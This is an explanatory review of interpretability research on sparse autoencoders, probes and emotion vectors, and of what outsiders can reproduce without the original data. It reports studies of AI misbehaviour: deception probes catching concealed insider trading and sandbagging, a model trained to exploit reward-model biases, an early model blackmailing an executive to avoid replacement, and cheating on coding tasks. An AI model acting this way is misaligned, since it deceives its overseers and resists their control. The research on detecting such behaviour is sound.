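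The public and private NLAs also differ in their data. For the Claude versions, about 95% of the text resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open versions, the researchers weighted chat data at 50% in the final stage of training. kitft names the two sources on the model card for the Qwen version, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, as WildChat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations, and Ultra-FineWeb, a public set of web pages. Any comparison between the Qwen and Claude tools therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

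The published measure of quality is also of limited help, because a description can help rebuild an activation and still contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the tool does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The NLAs in their study reached 0.6 to 0.8, and the Qwen version reached 0.752 on its own training set. The researchers found that NLA descriptions sometimes contained invented details, such as the name of a specific king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. The rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

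Closed models can make it hard to reproduce even the behaviour that an interpretability finding is supposed to explain. In what they describe as a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a reward formula that gave credit only for even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. The researchers report that this doesn't appear to replicate through the public interface, because it depends on particular sampling settings and small details of the prompt. An outsider who tried it without that warning might conclude that the original result was false.

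For the Jacobian lens, publishing the fitting texts would help less than it would for the emotion study. Gurnee and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 prompts. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

which measures how a small change to an activation at that layer changes the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones, averaged over tokens and prompts. Calculating these derivatives requires access to the inside of the model. Anyone with all 1,000 prompts could fit the same kind of lens to Qwen or Gemma, but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

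OpenAI, whose work is not in the table, has also supported a release of this kind. It worked with Neuronpedia on a visualizer for weight-sparse transformers, which are models with most of their connections set to zero. The visualizer covers a Python code model that OpenAI trained for the research.

### Public SAEs and complete releases

None of the seven works releases a finished SAE while withholding its training text, although the training data of public SAEs can be incompletely documented, as with Qwen Scope. Korznikov and colleagues describe their data unusually fully. They trained on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 512 tokens, and they give the learning rate, the batch size and the public software library they used. When they wrote the paper, they had promised to release their code and SAEs but had not yet done so.

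Even without a public SAE's training text, outsiders can run the SAE on any text, see when each feature is active, and steer the model with it. A missing feature is harder for them to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a finding by Bricken and colleagues about a model that had learned about certain biases from synthetic documents. SAEs trained without those documents didn't learn clear features for the biases, although the model had learned about them. An auditor who finds no deception feature in an SAE therefore needs a good description of its training text before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

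Van der Ben and colleagues come closest to releasing everything. Outsiders can download their two models, code and dataset, and the human ratings they compare their vectors with come from a published lexicon. The dataset is small enough to read, with nine stories per emotion from each model. The small size also weakens the evidence, because an average over nine stories is more sensitive to odd details than one over the 1,200 stories per emotion that Anthropic used.

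In this sample, none of the three works on closed models has fully public fitting texts, compared with two of the four on open models. With so few works, this may be a coincidence. If the pattern were common, it would be a problem, because outsiders would have the least material for the models that people use most.

### Open weights and open pretraining data

"Open" can refer to the weights alone or to the pretraining data as well. The developers of most open models in the table, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, have published the weights but not the full pretraining text. A fully open model comes with both. Van der Ben and colleagues describe Apertus-8B as having open weights, training data and code. The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia, an older example, on a published text collection called the Pile. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are also fully open.

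Outsiders don't need the pretraining data to recompute a probe or a vector, but the data would let them check whether the model had already seen the validation texts, which could make those texts unusually predictable for it. The data can also help explain why a model has a particular representation. Van der Ben and colleagues found that their two models represent an emotion's pleasantness at different depths, but they couldn't attribute this to training data because the models also differ in architecture and post-training. A better test would use two fully open models that differ only in their data.

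Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used training data to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers searched the training data and found malformed examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. These examples are much better evidence than the descriptions alone, and only Anthropic could have collected them. With an open-weight model, outsiders could have found the same signs of Russian in the activations, but they would have had no training data in which to search for the cause.

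In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Synthetic documents in the pretraining data described these biases. Agents that could search this data often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no added advantage. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem lay there and mostly searched in the wrong place. NLAs helped most when agents had no training data, because the agents could still find the cause, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. For this one planted problem, searching the pretraining text worked at least as well as reading the model's internals, but outsiders could search that text only if the model were fully open.

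## How much does the choice of data change the result?

Missing fitting data would matter little if all sensible datasets gave the same result. Researchers can test this on open models by changing the data while keeping the model and code fixed, which removes two of the four sources of difference between studies. They can also keep the data and change only the random seed, which sets a tool's starting values. This gives a baseline for how much two results would differ even if the developer had published everything.

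### Similar scores from different features

SAE features vary a lot between training runs even when the data stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on identical data from Llama-3-8B with different seeds, and only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead. They trained four types of SAE on three open models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million.

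To compare two SAEs, researchers need to decide when two features are the same. Each feature has two directions to compare, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The usual measure of similarity between two directions a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The Hungarian matching algorithm then pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. Ghosh and colleagues did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines exceeded 0.7. Chance would almost never produce such a match, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees, so even shared features can differ noticeably.

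Percentages from different papers aren't always comparable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar strict definition of a shared feature, but also reports the fraction of features whose decoder direction has any counterpart above 0.7, a looser criterion.

ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both set most features to zero, ReLU by cutting off negative values and BatchTopK by keeping only the largest values in a batch. For Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues found the following agreement with the 500-million-token SAE.

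| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The standard scores changed much less. Replacing the real activations with one ReLU SAE's reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. Over the same range, the SAE's automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a written description of that feature, rose from 0.703 to 0.712.

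Being paired in both matchings is weak evidence that two features mean the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small dataset responded to medical words, especially ones about cancer and disease, while its partner from the large dataset responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The agreement figures may also be higher than an outsider would get. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values during training, so some of the agreement could come from a shared start rather than the data. An outsider wouldn't normally have the developer's starting values.

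The choice of texts matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the second method raised the average size of the activations by 28.8%. It gave better interpretability scores in 79% of the comparisons but worse reconstruction. A developer who reports only "5 million tokens of web text" therefore leaves out the sampling method, which affects the result.

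Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs fitted to a full dataset and to a random fraction of it converge on the same features as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that only one set of features achieves the lowest possible loss. If several sets achieve it, two teams with unlimited data could still end up with different features.

### Can the benchmarks tell SAEs apart?

Similar scores could mean that two SAEs are equally good, or that the tests are too crude to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, investigated this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin first scored one released SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope five times, changing only the benchmark's random seed. Since the SAE was identical each time, any spread in the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores have to differ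 by about

Δ* = 3.93 s

before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level. The size of this threshold varied widely:

| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | Accuracy of probes built from a few SAE features, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | How well written descriptions predict activity | 0.839 | 0.016 |
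| Sparse probing, 1 feature | Accuracy of single-feature probes, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | Whether removing features corrects a biased probe | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 features | Whether removing features harms one probe and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP at this setting, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

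Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all, because they have worse problems than noise. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also tested both scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs recovered the known features.

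The remaining tests are still poor at telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics showed a difference between variants that was clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine metrics, the best variant was different for each seed, so a team that trained each variant once would have reported a different winner depending on the seed it used.

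This weakens part of the evidence from Ghosh and colleagues. They found TPP remarkably insensitive to the amount of data, but because TPP can't identify a good SAE, a stable score is weak evidence that SAE quality stayed the same. Their two interpretability scores, 0.703 and 0.712, also differ by less than Chanin's threshold of 0.016, although that threshold comes from a different SAE. The reconstruction results don't have this problem, so they still support the finding that SAEs with very different features can reconstruct activations about equally well.

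### Probes on unfamiliar text

A probe is easier to test than an SAE because researchers know what it is supposed to detect. They can fit it on one kind of text and score it on another. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful intent in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They fitted probes to activations from Gemma 2 9B, using two public datasets, HarmBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones. To make classification harder, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also included harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as counting its words.

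The training set had 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on this test. Probes built from a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes built from about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the main test. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

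One such pattern, which almost went unnoticed, was that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well by looking for question marks. The team found this by inspecting an SAE feature that separated the two groups, and then removed this and other formatting differences. The probe that scored 0.999 was therefore fitted on cleaned data. An outsider who downloaded the same two public datasets but didn't know about the cleaning could end up with a probe that partly detects question marks. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole test, because some of the unfamiliar examples came from an internal Google dataset.

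Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods, including logistic regression. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on the test set. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were among the options. They also cut the training set to as few as two examples and made the classes as unequal as 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAE probes an average advantage. When they mislabeled up to half the training examples, a single SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression.

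They also tested eight datasets with a shift between training and test, such as a change of language, and logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes there too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". Its SAE probe used eight features, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the shifted test by 0.024, so the other seven had slightly hurt performance there, although they were useful on the training texts.

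These two studies support using simple linear probes rather than SAE probes, at least for properties that people can label reliably. The evidence for robustness to new data is narrower because it depends mainly on one property, harmful intent, which a reader can usually recognize from the prompt.

### Scripted lies and a model's own lies

Deception is harder to study because researchers need examples of a model actually being deceptive. The easiest solution is to script them. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues fitted one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on responses in which Llama-3.3-70B behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

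Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. These results are the best evidence here that a probe fitted on artificial examples can work on a model's own behavior. The researchers still consider the performance insufficient for a robust defense.

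Other work gives reasons to expect deception probes to fail on new kinds of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a deception probe weights most heavily seem to reflect surface features of its fitting data. The researchers had a language model judge which principal components of the activations looked relevant to deception in general, then refitted the probe on those alone. On insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and one trained directly on the test data, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. So the activations contained useful information that the original probe had weighted badly.

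Which model wrote a text can be one of these surface features. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues fitted probes to numerical representations of text, not to the activations of the model that wrote it. The probes detected 89% of the sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote a text. Activation probes may not fail in the same way, but anyone who fits one with deceptive text from one model and honest text from another should check for this problem.

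Collecting a model's own lies would remove this confound. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked open models questions in a neutral context, asked again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the earlier ones. They collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings and eight model families. Then they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half.

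The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely above the result of simply asking the model. The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. One trained on a model's denial that it could read pictures made from text characters also worked on a model pretending to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Adding more kinds of training data didn't fix the poor transfer. These results make it less likely that the artificial origin of the training data is the only obstacle, but they don't refute the earlier probe results, because the detectors were fine-tuned models and not probes on activations.

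The labels may be an even bigger obstacle. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their examples, about 25% of the labels changed. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer, and a model playing a public-relations role may not represent its answer as a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained specifically to deceive did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. If a detector flags nothing in such a model, it might have missed a lie, or there might have been no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore consider both good and bad results from these models hard to interpret.

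### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found areas of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and describes a similar one on a language model. Researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights, then fitted a probe to predict whether each review was positive. The probe did better than chance, even though the model was untrained.

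A probe can work even on a random network, because different words still produce different activations and the probe can learn which ones go with good reviews. So when a probe succeeds on a trained model, the information could have come from the words rather than from anything the model learned to compute.

The paper's remedy is to compare each finding with an explicit alternative hypothesis about the network. Random weights test whether the words and the architecture are enough to produce the result. A partly trained version of the model tests whether the property depends on later training. Shuffled labels test whether the method would find a pattern in any grouping of the texts. If a researcher runs B such comparisons and b of them score at least as high as the real result, then

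p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

When none of 20 comparisons is as high as the real result, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Many of these checks need at most one run of the model, so the compute required is rarely a good reason to omit them.

Comparison with random weights wouldn't catch every confound. Text length and question format would probably be detectable in a random network too, so the comparison would expose a probe that relied on them. But a random network doesn't encode which texts are probable, so a "truth" probe that really measured probability would easily outperform the random network and still be mislabeled. The paper also warns that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and a successful comparison with random weights doesn't show which one is right. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

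SAEs can get similar automated interpretability scores whether or not the underlying model was trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. At the largest model size, the scores for SAEs from the trained and randomized models overlapped. As a control, they also replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the score fell nearly to chance.

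The trained and random networks did differ in a way the score didn't measure. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. A description such as "the word *average*" can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Among the smaller models, random networks also had lower interpretability scores than trained ones, so the scores don't always overlap.

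Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder at random values, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. The third version is only partly random, because its decoder directions can move by up to 37 degrees and its encoder learns freely. Still, high scores on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

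The same problem appears more directly with artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types found only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. The missed features were mostly the infrequent ones, which is a concern for anyone looking for a state, such as deception, that might occur only rarely.

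### Which tests can outsiders run?

Outsiders need the original data for some of these tests but not for others.

| Test | Original fitting data | What else outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| Score a released SAE again with new seeds | Not needed | The SAE and its open-weight model |
| Train SAEs with other seeds or other texts | Not needed | An open-weight model and computing power |
| Train SAEs on a randomized network | Not needed | The architecture, public text and computing power |
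| Try a finished probe on new kinds of text | Not needed | The probe, access to activations and labeled texts |
| Refit a published probe on a randomized network | Texts and labels | The architecture |
| Refit a probe with shuffled labels | Stored activations and labels are enough | Nothing from the model |
| Classify the fitting texts by word counts | Texts and labels | Nothing from the model |

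The first three tests can show that a method is unreliable in general, as Chanin and Heap and colleagues did with public models, but not whether a particular probe for a closed model relies on an accidental pattern in its fitting data. The last test can show this, and it takes the least effort of any in the table. Noël used this kind of check to separate "testing" from "deployment" prompts almost perfectly without using a model. A developer could make the test possible by publishing only the texts and labels, keeping the weights, activations and probe private.

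### When is instability harmless?

A defender of SAEs could reply that different features don't matter if the tool works equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed, and measured how often each feature from one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either almost all of the other SAEs or almost none.

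The unstable features looked unimportant. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words much more often, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and different sets of features can be equally valid descriptions of the same region.

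But a few unstable features have a large effect on a model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by how much removing each one worsens those predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is compatible with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, who removed large random groups of features, where a few dozen exceptional ones would barely affect the result. The instability matters in practice because researchers often pick features to study from the top of such rankings.

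This instability arises because a single direction dominates the activations, accounting for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models the paper studied. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, so no unique set of features achieves the lowest loss. When the researchers removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, already had match rates of 87% and 92%. The instability is therefore partly fixable, and anyone with an open model can check for it by training a few SAEs with different seeds.

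The reply therefore works for uses that depend on many features together, such as reconstructing activations. It fails when a developer names one feature as the model's representation of deception, or reports that no such feature exists, because another seed or body of text might have given a different answer. Linear probes avoid this problem when the property has reliable labels and the researchers have cleaned the data, as in the harmful-intent study. Lie detectors have scored similarly on some datasets, but their labels are much less reliable, and success at detecting one kind of lie is weak evidence that they will detect another.

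Even the assumption that the downstream use is unaffected needs testing on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues fitted one probe to the original activations and another to an SAE's reconstruction of them. The second probe's AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the first's on test texts like those used for fitting, a difference most people would ignore, but it was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar texts.

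## What happened when others rebuilt the emotion study without its data?

The emotion study is a good test of how far outsiders can get without the original texts, because several have tried to reproduce it. Sofroniew and colleagues published it in April 2026. That month, Hong (2026) repeated the first part on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*. Van der Ben and colleagues followed in June with two small open models, and Hollowell in September with Gemma 2 27B. All three had to produce their own stories, and their results matched the original much more closely on some findings than on others.

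### What Anthropic did and found

Sofroniew and colleagues studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts internally and whether those representations affect its behavior. They did not claim that Claude feels anything. They started with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbor wanting to install a fence or a chef receiving a harsh review. For each combination of word and situation, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories.

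The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each emotion from the model's activations on these stories, taken about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They then used neutral dialogues to remove confounds.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is), and Claude's 171 emotion vectors varied along similar dimensions. The first principal component accounted for about 27% of their variance and corresponded to valence, while the second accounted for about 14% and corresponded to arousal. The researchers compared these components with ratings that Russell and Mehrabian had collected from people in 1977, which covered 45 of the 171 emotions. The correlations were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

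The vectors also responded to situations that nobody had labeled with an emotion. As the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and "calm" less active. In another experiment, Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, from helping people to defrauding them. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, then added emotion vectors while Claude read half of the activities. According to Hong's account of the original figures, the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly a vector's activity predicted Claude's preferences, the more it raised the ratings when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

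The misbehavior results came from two further tests. In the first, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering toward anger also raised it, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

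The second test used coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. The "desperate" vector increased cheating, sometimes while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. That would make the vector useful for monitoring, since someone reading only the text would have had no warning. This also makes it more important to know whether the vector measures desperation.

### What outsiders had to supply

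Anthropic published its emotion words, topics and prompts, but not its stories, neutral dialogues or code. Hong lists six details that the paper leaves out, five of them about the preference and steering experiments. They include which layers the researchers steered, which tokens they changed and how they divided the activities into steered and unsteered halves.

The sixth is the number of neutral dialogues used to clean the vectors. Hollowell generated 500 with Anthropic's prompt, Hong used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues, and van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories.

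Rebuilding the study took little computing power. Hong generated 205,200 stories of about 100 to 150 words each, apparently with Llama itself, in about 16 hours on two A30 graphics processors. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the stories and used about 30 hours on faster processors for the rest of the project, mostly to extract activations.

Hong didn't follow Anthropic's published list of emotions exactly, although Hong's comparison of methods marks the 171 emotions as a match with the original. The emotions that correlate most strongly with Llama's preferences include "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", none of which is on Anthropic's list. The replacements may make little difference to the overall results, but readers could spot them only because Anthropic had published its list.

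The researchers who rebuilt the study also differed in what they released. Van der Ben and colleagues published all their stories. Hollowell published the vectors, the neutral dialogues, the code and 300 sample stories, but only instructions for regenerating the full set of stories. Hong describes the code and data as released in the report, but promises to release them in the accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026).

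### The closest rebuild

Hollowell kept every choice Anthropic had disclosed but changed the subject model to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Anthropic's paper is fairly detailed, but it still left many other decisions open.

| Step | What Hollowell kept | What Hollowell had to supply or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | The words, topics, prompt, number of stories and writer (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 205,200 new stories |
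| Vectors | Averaging from the 50th token, then subtracting the overall average | Nothing beyond technical settings |
| Confound removal | The prompt and the 50% threshold | 500 new dialogues, and a separate removal at each layer |
| Layer | "About two-thirds" of the way through | Layer 31 of 46 |
| Comparison with people | The 1977 ratings of 45 emotions | Whether to compute the components from all 171 emotions or only those 45, and which end of each component counts as positive |
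| Check of the stories | Ten stories for each of 30 emotions | Rules for judging them |

Hollowell read the 300 stories in the last row and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, though no second reader checked these judgments. The vectors gave results close to Claude's. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and their correlations with human ratings were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal.

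The emotions also fell into similar groups in Gemma and Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues had used an algorithm to sort Claude's emotion vectors into ten groups, such as joy, anger and fear. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, Gemma's groups matched Claude's at 0.66 on average. That is almost as closely as two runs of the algorithm on Gemma's own vectors matched each other, at 0.69. The runs differ because the algorithm starts from random points.

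Although 0.67 is almost the same as the original 0.66, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell required each axis to be stable across layers and across sets of emotions, and arousal was not. At layer 26, its correlation with the second component was −0.41, and it became reliably positive only from layer 27. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in about two-thirds of them. This sensitivity to the set of emotions also explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal in three other models.

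Hollowell's test is stricter than the one Anthropic applied to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues had already noted that arousal was spread over the second and third components, depending on the layer. Claude's arousal axis might fail Hollowell's test too, but outsiders can't check without Claude's vectors. Hollowell's conclusion is not evidence that the original 0.66 was a mistake.

Hollowell's most useful addition was a baseline that averaged the same stories' token embeddings before any of the network's layers had processed them. Vectors built this way correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, but with arousal ratings at only 0.18. Happy and miserable stories use different words even when they don't name the emotion, so the embeddings alone can reflect valence.

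Part of the valence result therefore comes from the stories' vocabulary and what the embeddings encode about it, though the layers raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.72. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell's later study, also measures how much the words alone reveal. Hollowell split the topics into two halves and, using only word counts, correctly matched about 88% of the emotions in one half to the same emotions in the other. Anthropic could run both baselines on Claude's stories, and anyone could run the word-count baseline if the stories were public.

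### Is 0.72 really lower than 0.81?

The valence correlation in Gemma is 0.09 below the one in Claude. To see whether chance could explain a gap of this size, researchers can put a confidence interval around Gemma's result. Correlations can't go above 1, which makes their errors lopsided, so the usual method first converts r to a scale where the errors are more even:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For r = 0.72, Fisher's z is 0.908. With n = 45 emotions, its standard error is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√42 = 0.154. The 95% interval for z is 0.908 ± 1.96 × 0.154, or 0.605 to 1.210, which converts back to correlations of 0.54 to 0.84. The original correlation of 0.81 lies inside that range. Hollowell got nearly the same interval, 0.54 to 0.85, by repeatedly resampling the 45 emotions.

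This interval is wide because only 45 emotions were rated, so more stories would hardly narrow it. When Hollowell resampled the stories behind each vector in the later study, the valence correlation typically moved by only 0.003. Having the original stories wouldn't narrow the interval much either, although it would show whether Claude had written them differently from Hollowell's set.

But the interval doesn't establish that the two models represent valence equally well. It treats the 45 emotions as a random sample, whereas both models' correlations use the same 45. An emotion that fits the human ratings badly will tend to lower both correlations, so much of the uncertainty is shared and should cancel when comparing the models. For changes in arousal between sizes of Gemma 2, Hollowell found that accounting for this overlap cut the standard error to about a quarter of its size.

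Claude and Gemma differ by 1.0 standard error on valence in a standard test that ignores the overlap, which could easily be chance. If accounting for the overlap also cut the standard error to a quarter, they would differ by about four standard errors, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. The true reduction is probably smaller, because Claude and Gemma have less in common than two Gemma models. To calculate it, outsiders would need Claude's position on the first component for each of the 45 emotions. Anthropic published these positions only as points on a graph, and a table of them would do more to settle the question than another 205,200 stories.

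### When only the stories change

If the gap is real, it could come from the model, the stories, the code or some mixture of these. To separate the effects of the model and the stories, Van der Ben and colleagues ran two models on two sets of stories with the same code. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote 1,539 stories, nine per emotion, and each model then read both sets. At every layer, they correlated the first component with valence ratings and the second with arousal ratings, this time from a modern lexicon. They report the highest correlations as follows.

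| Subject model and axis | Apertus stories | Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus-8B, arousal | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, arousal | 0.21 | 0.41 |

For arousal, the average effect of switching from Apertus stories to Gemma stories is

½[(0.45 − 0.17) + (0.41 − 0.21)] = 0.24

and the average effect of switching from the Apertus model to the Gemma model is

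½[(0.21 − 0.17) + (0.41 − 0.45)] = 0

The choice of stories, rather than the choice of model, accounts for nearly all of the variation in arousal. Both models, including Apertus, scored higher on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's. For valence, the same calculation gives 0.04 for the stories and 0.07 for the model, so valence was much less sensitive than arousal to which model wrote the stories.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more physical signs of arousal and vary more in intensity, but they haven't tested this. Apertus's stories are also longer, averaging about 215 words to Gemma's 144. Because the stories are public, anyone could shorten the Apertus ones and see whether the gap in results closes.

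The estimate of 0.24 is rough. With nine stories per emotion and only one batch from each writer, some of the effect could be chance. Two of the peaks the researchers quote also differ from their own layer-by-layer results, which give 0.21 instead of 0.17 for Apertus on its own stories and 0.43 instead of 0.41 for Gemma on its own. With these values, the effect of the stories is 0.23 and the effect of the model is about 0.01 in favor of Apertus, so the conclusion is the same.

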